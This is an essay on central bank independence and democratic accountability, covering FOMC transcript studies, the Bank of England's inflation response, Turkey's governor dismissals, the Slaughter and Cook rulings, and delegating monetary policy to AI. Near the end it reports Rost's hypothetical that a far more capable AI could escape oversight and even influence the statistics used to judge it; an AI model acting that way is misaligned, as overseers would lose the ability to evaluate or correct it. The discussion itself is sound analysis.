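Officials may become harder to understand when their results are poor. King's College London's *Central bank shifts tone when reputation is threatened, study finds* (2026) describes an analysis of more than 900 speeches by members of the Bank of England's rate committee. After bad press, members talked more about ordinary people's lives. But when inflation moved further from target or unemployment rose, they talked less about people and sounded more like technical experts.

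### Minutes, votes and transcripts

Published votes let outsiders judge individual officials as well as the committee. The Bank of England reports how each member voted, and members explain their choices to Parliament. One member's report on her own record (Greene, 2026) explains why she voted to cut rates in May 2025 and then to hold them. The ECB has published accounts of its meetings since 2015 but does not say how each member voted. Withholding votes protects governors of national central banks from pressure at home but also makes them harder to hold to account.

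Transcripts reveal the most, but officials have worried that publishing them would stop people from speaking freely. Alan Greenspan, then chair of the Fed, warned Congress that publication would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". The Fed had taped its rate-setting meetings since the 1970s to help staff write the minutes, and members believed that staff then erased the tapes. Most members learned only in October 1993, when the Fed was under pressure from Congress, that staff had kept typed transcripts. The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts with a five-year delay, and later did the same for new ones.

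Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, used this surprise to test Greenspan's fear. They followed the 19 members serving at the time and compared what they said in the four years before and after the discovery. They separated two parts of each meeting. In the first, members reported on the economy, usually from prepared notes. In the second, Greenspan proposed a policy and the others responded.

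| Average change per member | Discussion of the economy | Discussion of policy |
|---|---|---|
| Words spoken | +9.5% | +29.9% |
| Separate statements | No clear change | −15.7% |
| Questions asked | No clear change | −29.4% |
| Numbers cited | +53.2% | +44.6% |

Members made longer speeches with more data, but debated policy with one another less. This partly supports Greenspan, although the change may also have come from the Fed's light editing of the transcripts, which began after 1993 and could have removed short remarks, or from monetary economics, which was becoming more technical anyway.

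Hansen and colleagues therefore also compared newer and more experienced members at the same meetings. Newer members' reputations are less settled, so they have more to gain from impressing people outside the committee, and publication should affect them more. Anything else that changed the meetings for everyone, such as the state of the economy, would not affect the difference between the two groups.

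The newer members did change more. They cited more numbers and covered a wider range of topics when discussing the economy, which suggests that publication led them to prepare more thoroughly. Publication also seems to have made them more cautious when discussing policy, where they spoke up less often, kept to fewer topics and used less of the language associated with dissent.

The researchers compared the two effects by measuring whether colleagues took up the topics a member raised. Newer members became more influential after 1993, especially with Greenspan. Hansen and colleagues conclude that the benefit of better preparation was at least as large as the harm from conformity. But influence is an indirect measure of decision quality, because a committee can adopt a newcomer's topics and still make a poor decision. The study also covers only one committee under one unusually dominant chair.

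Officials can also settle their disagreements before the meeting. Calomiris (2020) argues from voting records that this happens at the Fed. Governors in Washington cast 204 dissenting votes between 1957 and 1993 but only four in the next 20 years, while presidents of the regional banks cast 72 in that later period. Publication alone cannot explain the difference, since it applied to both groups. Governors work in the same buildings as the chair, and one former governor recalled that Greenspan would visit each of them before a meeting to explain which way he was leaning. Hansen and colleagues found stronger effects among the regional presidents alone, so private talks in Washington probably do not explain their results.

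### Appointments

Elected politicians have more direct influence when they choose new officials, and who chooses the Fed's officials seems to affect how they vote. The president and the Senate choose the Fed's governors, while the regional banks' boards choose the bank presidents, subject to the governors' approval. Calomiris reports that 78 percent of the regional presidents' dissents were for tighter policy, compared with 28 percent of the governors'. Some of this gap may come from differences in career or location, but it is consistent with politicians choosing people who worry more about jobs.

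Legislators can also reject a candidate. In 2020 the US Senate blocked Judy Shelton, a Trump nominee to the Fed's board who had questioned the need for its independence. Britain's Treasury Committee, the group of MPs that oversees the Bank of England, has no veto over appointments, but its questioning can still lead to a resignation. Charlotte Hogg resigned as a deputy governor in March 2017, two weeks after a hearing, because she had failed to declare that her brother held a senior job at Barclays, which the Bank supervised. MPs could judge her conduct and candour without deciding whether interest rates were too high.

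Appointments correct policy slowly because long terms keep most officials in place. New appointments can also do damage, as the evidence on political changes of governor showed. A government can use a vacancy to appoint either a better forecaster or a friend, and outsiders may not know which it has done until inflation changes.

### How the Bank of England answered for the inflation surge

Gulliver-Needham reports in *Chancellor Hunt reaffirms commitment to BoE's 2% inflation target* that British inflation rose above its target after July 2021 and was still 4.6 percent in October 2023, a year after its peak. The governor wrote the first letter about the surge in September 2021. At the time, the committee expected the higher costs to be temporary, and it did not raise interest rates until December. Publishing this view did little to correct it, because many outside forecasters were making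 the same mistake.

| Safeguard | Who asked | Who answered | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letters | The chancellor | The governor, about every three months | The Bank gave regular explanations but received no new target |
| Annual remit | The chancellor could have changed the target | No answer required | The target stayed at 2 percent |
| Treasury Committee | MPs | The governor, the chief economist and the chair of the Bank's board | MPs drew attention to the Bank's forecasting |
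| Outside review | The Bank's board | Ben Bernanke, then the Bank | The Bank changed how it prepares and presents forecasts |
| Appointments | Ministers, as terms ended | No answer required | The governor stayed in office |

Chancellors had several opportunities to criticize the Bank or change its instructions. In HM Treasury's *Remit for the Monetary Policy Committee (MPC)* (2023), Jeremy Hunt instead wrote that monetary policy was "working as it should" and thanked the committee. A year later HM Treasury (2024), by then under the Labour chancellor Rachel Reeves, repeated the phrase and cited the fall in inflation from its peak. The Bank could hardly have failed by that standard, since inflation was likely to fall once energy prices stopped rising.

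MPs pressed harder in 2023. The Bank's list of correspondence shows that its chief economist, Huw Pill, answered the Treasury Committee's questions about inflation forecasts and models, and that the committee exchanged letters about forecasting with the chair of the Bank's board. In July, after months of criticism, the board commissioned Bernanke, a former chair of the Fed, to review the Bank's forecasting.

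Bernanke reported in April 2024 that the Bank's forecasts had become much less accurate during the surge, but that other central banks and outside forecasters had done about as badly. He also found that staff were using outdated software and that the Bank's main economic model had serious weaknesses. His 12 recommendations included replacing the software, improving the models and publishing scenarios to show what might happen if the main forecast proved wrong. He advised the committee to place less emphasis on that forecast.

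The Bank acted on at least part of this advice. Bailey (2026) recalls in *Remaining Anchored* that the Bank built scenarios into its decisions in response to the review. But Taylor (2026) argues in *Central reservations* that the central forecast has been and will remain central to the committee's work. Scenarios may help members notice sooner that inflation is lasting longer than they expected. They have been tested in 2026, as the war in Iran raised energy prices and inflation reached 3.3 percent in March, but it is too early to say whether they have improved decisions.

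The review had a larger practical effect than the letters, probably because Bernanke could examine the Bank's methods in detail and recommend specific changes. But it was about forecasting, and it did not settle whether the committee should have raised rates sooner given what it knew, or whether the committee had put too much weight on output. The Bank's board also commissioned the review, so the Bank had a large say in which questions Bernanke would answer.

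### Reasons, public comment and courts for regulators

Regulators usually have to consult people before they decide. Under the US Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency generally has to publish a proposed rule, let anyone comment, and explain the final version. People harmed by the rule can then go to court, where judges may cancel it if the agency exceeded its powers, skipped the required procedure, or acted in an "arbitrary" or "capricious" way. In practice, an agency has to respond to important objections and show how the evidence supports its choice.

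Judicial review can overturn a regulator's decisions. In 2010 the SEC adopted a rule that would have made it easier for shareholders to nominate company directors. Business groups sued, and a federal appeals court struck the rule down the next year because the SEC had not properly assessed the rule's economic effects. The SEC did not appeal, and the rule never took effect. Supporters of the decision could say that it held an unelected agency to its duty to analyse its rules properly. Critics thought that the judges, who were also unelected, had replaced the agency's economic judgement with their own.

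In Britain, energy network companies challenged several of Ofgem's price controls in 2021. Ofgem had reduced their allowed returns because it expected them to beat their other targets. The competition authority ruled that this reduction was wrong, but rejected the companies' larger complaint that their basic return was too low. The appeal corrected one decision without giving the companies control of prices. The correction still cost customers money, and few of them could have paid for a similar case to lower their bills.

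Public comment has the same bias towards organized groups. Jason and Susan Webb Yackee found in a 2006 study of American rules that agencies were more likely to make changes that business commenters wanted. A large number of comments does not necessarily correct this bias. When the Federal Communications Commission proposed to repeal its rules on equal treatment of internet traffic in 2017, it received more than 22 million comments. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. Broadband companies had paid for a campaign that produced about 8.5 million of them in favor of repeal, and a college student had submitted more than 7 million against it.

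These safeguards suit rules better than interest rates. If a central bank proposed a rate rise and invited comments for two months, investors would react at once, so the proposal would work much like a decision. Courts also rarely examine monetary policy, and the German ruling of 2020 was an exception. The safeguards are easier to apply to a central bank's rules on bank capital, which can wait for consultation. Judges and commenters can examine the reasons for a rule even if nobody can measure its success, so the safeguards would address part of Bailey's problem, although banks would write many of the comments.

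### Control or explanation

Central bankers tend to regard these safeguards as real democratic control. In a September 2026 speech quoted in Scottish Financial News' *Andrew Bailey warns populism a 'serious challenge' to Bank of England's independence*, Bailey said that independence means "insulation from short-term political pressures within a democratic framework". On this view, Parliament chose the goal, ministers can revise the target every year, and officials have to defend their decisions in public. If ministers rarely intervene, they may be satisfied. Officials may also behave well because they know they will have to explain themselves, in which case the safeguards could work without anyone being punished.

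The inflation surge gives some support to the opposite view, held by critics such as Downey, that making the Bank explain its decisions does not amount to controlling them. Inflation reached more than five times the target, and the official response was mainly letters, hearings and better forecasting. No elected politician formally told the Bank to strike a different balance between inflation and jobs.

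However, the remit allows chancellors to give more direction than they have chosen to, so in Britain the lack of control is partly the choice of elected politicians. They may have held back to avoid blame, since a chancellor who specified how quickly inflation should return to 2 percent would share responsibility for the jobs lost in getting there. Critics of the ECB have a stronger case, because no elected body can revise the bank's target in this way, and MEPs who dislike its answers can only ask again at the next hearing.

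## Whether elected governments can take the power back

A government that dislikes an independent agency's decisions can try to change the terms of its delegation. If it can do so very quickly, investors and wage-setters have little reason to rely on the agency's promises, but if no election can undo the delegation, voters may be stuck with a policy they have come to reject. Democracies between these extremes differ considerably in how hard they make such changes, and some politicians have also found ways around the formal rules.

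### Repeal, override and treaty

A British government with a majority in Parliament could take back control of interest rates by repealing part of the 1998 Act. It could also use the Act's reserve power, which lets the Treasury, after consulting the governor, give the Bank of England directions if it concludes that the public interest and "extreme economic circumstances" require them. The Treasury's order would lapse after 28 days unless both Houses of Parliament approved it, and after three months in any case. No government has used this power, even in the 2008 financial crisis or the pandemic.

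Australia's government can override the Reserve Bank's policy without an emergency. Under the 1959 Act, the treasurer and the bank's board must first try to settle their disagreement. If they fail, the board sends the treasurer a statement of its views, and the treasurer can ask the governor-general, who acts on ministers' advice, to order a different policy. The government then accepts responsibility for that policy and must put the order and both sides' reasons before Parliament within 15 sitting days.

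No treasurer has used this power either, and in 2023 an independent review recommended abolishing it. The treasurer, Jim Chalmers, introduced a bill to do so, but former treasurers from both main parties objected, and the government lacked the votes in the Senate. In September 2024 the Greens said they would support the wider reform of the bank only if Chalmers used the power to cut interest rates. He refused. The reform that Parliament passed that November left the power in place.

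The override does not seem to have damaged the bank's credibility. Australian inflation averaged about 2.5 percent in the quarter-century after the bank adopted a target of 2 to 3 percent in 1993. The public procedure probably helps by making the power politically risky to use. However, an unused power can still affect decisions, since a board that expects an order may give way before it arrives.

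No government has a comparable power over the ECB. Every member state would have to ratify a treaty change under its own constitution, and Ireland usually needs a referendum to do so. Governments cannot easily remove their own central bank governors either. In 2018 Latvia's anti-corruption office barred the country's governor, Ilmārs Rimšēvičs, from his post during a bribery investigation. The EU's Court of Justice annulled the ban a year later because Latvia had not given it enough evidence of misconduct.

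European law protects some regulators in the same way. In 2021 the Court of Justice ruled that Germany had broken the 2009 energy directives because its government, rather than its regulator, set the method for calculating gas and electricity network charges. A German voter who wants ministers to make that decision would have to persuade other countries to change EU law. National governments agreed to these rules, but a later government cannot withdraw its consent without leaving the EU.

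### Turkey's dismissed governors

Formal rules matter less if a government can replace the people who apply them. A 2001 amendment to Turkey's central bank law made price stability the bank's main aim and let the bank choose how to pursue it. Those provisions stayed in force, but in July 2018, when Turkey adopted a presidential system, decrees gave President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan more control over appointing and dismissing senior officials. Erdoğan believed that high interest rates caused inflation, the reverse of what most economists think.

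| Governor | Dismissed | What the bank had done | Latest annual inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murat Çetinkaya | July 2019 | Kept its main interest rate at 24% | 15.7% |
| Murat Uysal | November 2020 | Cut the rate to 8.25%, then raised it to 10.25% as the lira fell | 11.9% |
| Naci Ağbal | March 2021 | Raised the rate to 19% | 15.6% |

Ağbal was governor for less than five months and lost the job two days after raising the interest rate by two percentage points. The lira fell by as much as 15 percent when markets reopened. The next governor, Şahap Kavcıoğlu, cut the rate from 19 to 14 percent between September and December 2021. Inflation reached 36 percent that December and 85.5 percent in October 2022. Expensive energy explains part of this, but no other large European economy had inflation anywhere near as high.

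After winning the 2023 election, Erdoğan reversed his interest rate policy within months, appointing officials who raised the rate to 50 percent by March 2024. People's trust was slower to recover, and inflation was still above 30 percent at the end of 2025.

### *Trump v. Slaughter* and the line of responsibility

In the United States, the challenge to independence also came through dismissals. In March 2025 President Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them that their continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, which was not a reason the statute allowed for firing them. Slaughter sued, and the lower courts sided with her because of *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 case in which the Supreme Court had upheld the same limit on removals after President Franklin Roosevelt fired an FTC commissioner.

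On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled against Slaughter by six votes to three and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. The 1935 judges had called the FTC's work "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial", and concluded that its commissioners did not exercise the president's executive power. Chief Justice John Roberts rejected this distinction, arguing that an agency exercises executive power when it enforces a law against private parties, and that the Constitution gives all of that power to the president alone. Because the FTC writes binding rules, decides cases itself and sues companies, he concluded that the president must be able to dismiss its commissioners at will.

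Roberts also argued that the president's power to dismiss officials makes them answerable to the voters, who choose the president. He quoted James Madison, who told Congress in 1789 that the power of removal preserves a "chain of dependence" from the lowest officers up to the president and from the president to the community. If many people share responsibility, Roberts argued, the public cannot tell whom to blame for a bad decision. He added that an agency protected from the president is still subject to politics, because it often becomes more subservient to Congress.

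This answers the objection that voters cannot remove unelected officials, but it gives voters only loose control. Someone who likes the president's foreign policy and dislikes the FTC's approach to mergers has only one vote to express both opinions, and a president in a second term cannot run again. Members of Congress are elected too, so an agency that responds to them is still under some democratic control.

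Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in dissent that Congress had been creating such commissions for well over a century and that more than a dozen presidents had gone along with it. She also pointed out that a rule reserving seats for both parties means little if the president can fire everyone from the other party. She expected the ruling to affect the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Consumer Product Safety Commission, among others.

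Congress still has ways to limit presidents' control of these agencies. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) suggests Congress could take back powers it had delegated, break agencies up, or forbid them to act with too few members present. It could also require more than a simple majority for each decision, so that at least one minority-party member would have to agree. But Justice Neil Gorsuch, who voted with the majority, expected a president to veto any bill that reduced these powers. Congress might then need two-thirds of both houses to override the veto.

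The ruling therefore moved power from the commissions to the president rather than back to Congress, which had delegated it. Congress gave the FTC wide powers on the understanding that no president would control how it used them, and Congress can no longer restore that condition with an ordinary law. The protection had lasted more than 90 years, and it ended without a repeal of the FTC's statute because a majority of judges read the Constitution differently from their predecessors.

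### *Trump v. Cook* and the exception for the Fed

The Court decided *Trump v. Cook* on the same day, by five votes to four. Only Roberts and Justice Brett Kavanaugh were in the majority in both cases. President Biden had appointed Lisa Cook to the Fed's board for a term that ran until 2038. On 20 August 2025 William Pulte, who ran the federal agency that oversees housing finance, published a letter accusing her of mortgage fraud. He alleged that in 2021, before joining the Fed, she had described two homes as her main residence at the same time to get better loan terms.

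Less than 30 minutes later, Trump wrote online that Cook "must resign, now!!!" Five days after that, he became the first president to try to fire a Fed governor. Cook denies the accusation, and prosecutors have not charged her, according to *Lawyers for Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook say White House hearing set up* (Rugaber, 2026). A district court ordered the Fed to keep her in office while she challenged the dismissal, and the government asked the Supreme Court to suspend that order.

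The Supreme Court refused. The government had argued that courts could not review a president's reasons, or that any concern about a governor's conduct, ability, fitness or competence was enough. Cook had argued that only poor performance in office or ineligibility for the post counted as cause. Roberts rejected all three positions and required a "substantial" reason. He said judges should consider how serious the misconduct is, how closely it relates to the governor's work, and whether the president really thinks the governor unfit or just wants a more agreeable replacement. Otherwise, he wrote, a president could use any past mistake as a pretext, and governors would have that in mind when they voted.

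The Court did not apply this test to Cook, because it found that Trump had not followed the right procedure. The president must explain the evidence to a governor with a fixed term, and give them a way to respond and a deadline, before making a decision. An exchange of documents is enough, and the governor has no right to a trial or a meeting with the president. Trump's online post contained no evidence and did not invite a reply. The Court also held that a governor can stay in office while a lawsuit continues, so a president cannot use an unlawful dismissal to create a vacancy that lasts for years.

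Nobody has established whether Cook misled a lender or, if she did, whether a false statement on a private loan would make her unfit to set interest rates, and these holdings left both questions open. The government could argue that a bank regulator has to be honest with banks. Cook could reply that she signed the loan documents before she joined the Fed. In a footnote, the Court allowed Trump to try again to remove her if he gave her proper notice, and she could then go back to court.

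The Court also upheld the limits on dismissing Fed governors, although the government had not challenged them. Roberts gave historical reasons. The president could appoint and remove only five of the 25 directors of the second national bank. Alexander Hamilton, the first Treasury secretary, had warned that even a "suspicion" of political control would destroy confidence in such a bank. After Jackson's veto ended the second bank, the country had repeated financial panics until Congress created the Fed. Roberts concluded that the Fed continues a tradition of keeping politics out of monetary policy.

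Justice Clarence Thomas, the only member of the Court to call the Fed's protection unconstitutional, disputed this history. The early banks had no power to regulate other banks and did not officially set monetary policy. The Fed's founders thought little of them and wanted to copy Germany's central bank. The early banks' charters also expired after 20 years, so Congress had to decide regularly whether to renew them, whereas it made the Fed permanent in 1927. The precedent therefore supports independence from the president, but it fits better with Downey's proposal for a charter that Congress must renew than with today's Fed.

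Justice Amy Coney Barrett thought the two rulings were in "serious tension". In *Slaughter*, the Court set a rule for every agency that enforces laws against private parties. The Fed is one such agency because it supervises banks and can seek penalties of up to $1 million a day. Barrett asked how history could support both a rule without exceptions and an exception for the Fed. She objected that the Court had settled the question in a few paragraphs when neither side had argued it, but she did not say that the Fed's protection was unconstitutional.

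Her criticism is hard to answer using the reasoning in *Slaughter*. If voters need to know whom to blame for a decision about mergers, they presumably also need to know whom to blame for their mortgage payments. The economic theory of commitment would distinguish interest-rate decisions from merger decisions more clearly. The majority in *Cook* mentioned that governments often favour short-term gains, but based the exception on history. Kavanaugh added a practical reason, writing that leaving the question open could have caused turmoil in the economy and confusion over whether Trump could dismiss several governors at once.

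The exception's limit is also uncertain. The majority approved the Fed's existing powers but did not suggest that Congress could add regulatory powers "attenuated from monetary policy". Barrett asked whether everything the Fed already does is close enough to monetary policy or whether its older powers survive only because they are old. If Congress wanted the Fed to police misleading advertisements for savings accounts, it might now have to give that task to an agency the president controls. Critics who want a narrower Fed may therefore get part of what they want without persuading Congress to shrink it.

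### The White House committee of inquiry

Trump took up the Court's invitation to try again. On 9 October 2026, he set up a committee to examine the accusation and wrote that Cook "shall" attend a hearing on 5 November, according to PBS News' *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook in latest effort* (2026). The White House called it a "committee of inquiry". *Cook* mentions that President William Howard Taft convened a committee of the same name before deciding whether to dismiss two officials.

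Cook's lawyer, Abbe Lowell, replied that the panel was "demonstrably biased" and that Cook would be at central bank meetings in Europe on the day of the hearing. She could not appear until after the Fed's meeting on 8 and 9 December. On 6 November both sides asked the judge to put the lawsuit on hold, according to Raw Story's *Trump sics ‘committee of inquiry’ on Lisa Cook after Supreme Court blocks* (2026). The hearing moved to 14 December.

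Lowell then announced that Cook would not attend. ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026) lists the panel's members as Kevin Hassett, Trump's top economic adviser, and two other Trump appointees, Andrea Lucas and Keith Sonderling. Lowell called the panel a "façade" for a decision Trump had already made. EconoTimes' *Cook’s Lawyer Says She Will Skip White House Hearing Under Current Terms* (2026) adds that Cook would consider appearing if the White House changed the panel and gave her time to study the evidence. Lowell objected particularly to Hassett, who he said had prejudged the case.

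Officials have warned that they may hold the hearing without Cook and treat her absence as a reason to believe the accusation. If she refuses to attend, she avoids lending respectability to a process she considers unfair, but a judge may later find that she turned down a chance to respond. The Supreme Court required notice and a chance to reply, but did not say that whoever hears the reply must be neutral, so a president can perhaps satisfy the requirement with a committee of loyal appointees. Cook's main protection would then be the rule that the reason for removing her must be substantial, which no court has yet applied to her case.

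As of early December 2026, Cook was still in office. If the committee recommends dismissing her and Trump does so, the courts will have to decide how serious the accusation is and how it relates to her work. Replacing her would change at most one of the 12 votes on interest rates. But if a court accepted a weak reason, a president could look for similar reasons to dismiss other governors. A majority of the board can also block the appointment of regional bank presidents.

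### Law, reputation and investors

The law has protected Cook much better than it protected Slaughter, though both had fixed terms and statutes that required a reason for dismissal. Cook kept voting on interest rates during her lawsuit. The Supreme Court let the administration keep Slaughter out of the FTC during hers, and she then lost. Their protection therefore depended on what judges would enforce for each agency. The law also does little to stop pressure short of dismissal. Earlier in 2026, the Justice Department tried to investigate Jerome Powell, then Fed chair, over testimony about a building renovation. A judge threw out the subpoenas and the department later dropped the case, as Rugaber reports, but other officials could still see what might happen to them.

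Officials also have their own reasons to resist political pressure. Trump chose Kevin Warsh to succeed Powell and repeatedly demanded lower interest rates, yet the Fed raised rates under Warsh in September 2026. Tucker would expect this of people who care about their reputation for doing the job. But it was one decision by a committee, made when war in the Middle East had raised energy prices. The Fed might also have raised rates sooner or further without the pressure.

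Investors can punish a president more quickly than courts can. On 21 April 2025 Trump called Powell a "major loser" for not cutting rates. US share prices fell by more than 2 percent that day and the dollar reached a three-year low, though investors were also worried about tariffs. The next day Trump said he had no intention of firing Powell. But investors reacted mildly when Trump tried to dismiss Cook that August, and share prices rose slightly the following day.

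Investors may have thought that one governor mattered little, or that the courts would keep her in office. If they were counting on the courts, their calm depended on legal protection and is not evidence that the protection was unnecessary. Financial losses also may not change a president's mind for long. In Turkey, the lira fell after Ağbal's dismissal, but Erdoğan still got the interest rate cuts he wanted.

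The American system has no open override like Australia's. An Australian treasurer who wanted lower interest rates could order them, but would have to explain the order to Parliament and answer for any inflation that followed. A president who thinks rates are too high can argue in public, wait for vacancies, ask Congress for a new law, or look for misconduct that would justify dismissing a governor. Dismissal can let a president change interest rate policy without proposing the change, for example by removing a governor over a mortgage form.

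## How far the precedent fits delegation to AI systems

A government that let an AI system set interest rates would face some of the questions it faced when it gave that job to a central bank, such as who chooses the goal and who answers for mistakes. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) describes giving AI a role in government as an extreme case of delegation to unelected institutions. But unlike a central banker, an AI system has no term of office, and somebody could change how it behaves without dismissing anyone.

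What AI is compared to affects which rules lawmakers consider. In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) argue that treating AI as a product, a platform or infrastructure captures only part of what it does. Product safety law, for example, focuses on the moment a system goes on sale. They would treat some AI systems as actors in society alongside people, states and companies. Comparing AI with an independent agency can also mislead, because the standards courts use to review agencies presuppose human officials.

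### Courts, contractors and formulas

Courts are a better comparison for AI systems that decide individual cases, such as who receives a disability benefit. Judges apply general rules to particular people, give reasons, and can be reversed on appeal. But they hear only the disputes that others bring to them, and they do not manage something like inflation from month to month.

Using AI resembles hiring a private contractor in that a government agency often buys the system from a company. The agency can change suppliers when the contract ends, but the company may know much more about the product and answers first to its owners. In 2016, Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consult a commercial score of defendants' risk of reoffending, although the developer kept secret how the score worked. However, a contractor usually carries out a policy rather than choosing it.

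Fixed formulas can replace political decisions. In 1972 the US Congress linked public pensions to consumer prices, so that payments would rise without a new vote. The law accidentally counted inflation twice for future pensioners, and Congress corrected it in 1977. Outsiders could find the error because the formula was in the statute. An AI system that has learned from data may contain no single line that someone could correct in this way.

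An independent agency is the closest of these precedents for an AI system that would have continuing discretion over a policy. For a system that only sorts benefit claims, a court or a formula is probably a better guide, whichever agency runs it.

### Friedman's computer

Milton Friedman wanted to replace the Fed with a computer decades before today's AI. In an interview published by the Cato Institute shortly before 2000, he said the computer would add the same amount of money to the economy "month after month, week after week, year after year". *Mac or PC?* (Mankiw 2007) quotes a later interview in which Friedman suggested growth of 3 to 5 percent a year in M2, a measure of money that includes cash and most household bank deposits.

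The idea rests on a simple relationship. Total spending equals the amount of money multiplied by the number of times each unit changes hands in a year. For small changes, this gives

$$m + v = \pi + g$$

where $m$ is the growth of money, $v$ the growth of its turnover, $\pi$ inflation and $g$ the growth of output. If money grows by 4 percent, output by 3 percent, and turnover stays the same, inflation is about 1 percent. But if people become nervous and hold on to their money, so that turnover falls by 5 percent, prices have to fall by about 4 percent for output to grow as before. A central banker could respond by creating more money, whereas Friedman's computer would carry on as usual.

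Friedman accepted that a talented manager would sometimes do better than the rule, but thought this would be rare. He believed a computer would have produced far better results in the 1930s and both world wars. He also shared the critics' worry about "unelected people" with enormous power, and complained that the Fed's performance depended too much on who was in charge. Balls described how deregulation in Britain changed the link between money and inflation, which suggests that the turnover of money is less steady than the rule requires.

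Friedman's proposal is a precedent for fixed formulas more than for AI, since a clerk with a calculator could follow the rule he wanted the computer to follow. He wanted to remove discretion, and a trained AI system would bring it back in another form, because it would respond to new circumstances in ways that nobody had written down.

Friedman also understood that a machine cannot force a government to follow its output. In an interview with the Academy of Achievement, he asked how to get the rule into law and how to make following it in the board members' own interest. He preferred to abolish the Fed and write a limit on money creation into the constitution, though he considered this politically impossible. The promise to limit money creation would then have depended on how hard the constitution was to amend, and the computer would not have strengthened it.

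### Who can reset the model

The earlier inflation example shows why control of the software matters. Suppose a government replaces Rogoff's conservative banker with a model that gives output a weight of 0.1, although society's weight is 0.5. People expect inflation of 0.6 percent and agree their wages accordingly. A minister who can change the model's settings now raises the weight to 0.5, and the model chooses

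$$\pi = \frac{0.5}{1+0.5}(0.6+6) = 2.2$$

| Situation | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Output above normal | Cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The weight stays at 0.1, as people expected | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0 | 9.18 |
| The minister raises it to 0.5 after people agree wages | 0.6% | 2.2% | 1.6 | 7.26 |
| People foresee the change | 3% | 3% | 0 | 13.5 |

Changing the weight reduces society's loss by 1.92, so the minister will change it unless doing so causes a loss at least that large. Once people realize this, they expect 3 percent inflation, just as they would if the minister set interest rates directly. Using the software doesn't commit the government to a policy unless the government also gives up control over the software.

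Besides changing the weight, a minister could get a similar result by choosing different training data, replacing the model with a newer version, or ignoring its answer. To give up all these options, the government would need a law that gave control of the model to other people and protected them from dismissal, and it would then again have an independent agency, which would use the model.

Software could make a government's broken promise either harder or easier to detect. When Turkey's president dismissed a central bank governor, investors knew at once and the lira fell. If a government changed a setting in the software instead, they might not notice until inflation rose. But if the government published the model and its data, anyone could run the model and check whether its result matched the official decision, which is a more direct check than anyone can make of a central banker's preferences.

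Publication works best if the model never changes, which brings back the trade-off between credibility and flexibility. A model trained on decades of low inflation might respond badly to a war or a pandemic, so somebody would need the power to retrain it. Whoever retrained it could also change how much weight it gives to jobs.

### What central banks do with AI now

Central banks use AI mainly to prepare decisions that people still make. The ECB's clearest example is a machine-learning model it has used in preparing monetary policy since the end of 2022. The model uses 60 indicators, including wages, costs, financial conditions and the prices companies expect to charge (Arce, Klieber and colleagues, 2026, *Navigating uncertain times with the help of artificial intelligence*).

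The model is a quantile regression forest, which consists of many decision trees. Each tree sorts past periods into groups using tests such as whether wages were growing faster than a certain rate. To make a forecast, the model finds the groups that match today's figures and uses the inflation that followed the past periods in those groups. Because those outcomes differ, it produces a range of likely inflation rates as well as an average.

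ECB staff compare this range with their official forecast. If the forecast is near the bottom of the range, inflation is more likely to turn out higher than they expect. In the second and fourth quarters of 2025, the range was mostly or entirely above the official forecast for core inflation (which leaves out energy and food), and actual core inflation was 0.2 percentage points above the forecast both times. When the official forecast was near the middle of the range, it was closer to the outcome. These results are encouraging, but they cover only a few quarters, and two of the four economists reporting them helped develop the model.

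The Czech National Bank has compared a machine's forecasts with those of its economists since 2023. Both use the same data and estimate the current quarter's economic growth on the same day. The economists can use all the bank's models and their own judgement, while the machine averages 1,000 simple models without human help. According to EconoTimes' *Czech central bank AI matches economists in GDP forecasts* (2026), the average error was 0.21 percentage points for the economists and 0.22 for the machine. The bank's governor said "The judge remains human", but predicted that the machine would soon be the better forecaster.

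Other uses of AI are further from interest rate decisions. The Bundesbank's MILA model evaluates euro area central banks' public statements (Cingari, *How AI is forcing central banks to rethink inflation and rates*, 2026). Central banks expect AI to affect cybersecurity most and monetary policy much less, according to *Banki centralne stawiają na AI. Cyberbezpieczeństwo przed polityką pieniężną* (CEO Magazyn Polska, 2026). Central banks that manage foreign reserves are also cautious. In a survey of ten central banks with about $6.5 trillion in assets, those that had gone furthest in adopting AI worried most about its risks, according to NDTV.

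### Whether overseers can judge the system

Forecasting is easy to delegate on grounds of expertise because official figures later show who was right. Officials at the Czech central bank can see that the machine forecasts about as well as the economists without following its 1,000 small models. No later figure can settle whether an interest rate decision was right, since that depends partly on how many jobs officials are willing to risk to lower inflation.

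Imitating a committee doesn't solve this problem. In *FedSight AI*, Hou, Rao and colleagues (2025) built a group of language-model agents that read economic data and the Fed's reports on regional business conditions, debate the options and vote. The system predicted the Fed's decisions at its 2023 and 2024 meetings with 93.75 percent accuracy, equivalent to 15 out of 16. But a system that had copied the Fed as accurately in 2021 would also have been late to raise interest rates.

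Rost argues that the precedent breaks down if overseers can no longer judge the agent for themselves. Legislators know less about monetary policy than central bankers do, but with help from staff economists they can see whether inflation is on target, assess a governor's explanation and eventually choose a new governor. These checks can work separately, so a secretive central bank may still have to answer questions, and a governor who answers badly may still be replaced.

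Rost expects the checks on an AI system to fail together if the system is far more capable than any human institution. Publishing its reasoning would not help if nobody could follow it, and nobody could tell whether to replace the system. The system might even influence the statistics people use to judge its performance. Rost distinguishes opacity, which better tools for examining AI might fix, from incomprehensibility, where people could see every step of the reasoning and still not follow it. Only incomprehensibility is a permanent obstacle to holding the system to account.

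This argument concerns a hypothetical superintelligence and does not apply to a tool like the ECB's forecasting model. It is also partly true by definition, because Rost calls a gap in ability "radical" when overseers can no longer evaluate the agent well enough for the checks to work. It is harder to say which systems would create such a gap, and for which tasks. For example, if an independent office measured inflation, people would still see the rate every month, whoever or whatever set interest rates. Rost therefore suggests limiting such a system to areas where people can assess the results.

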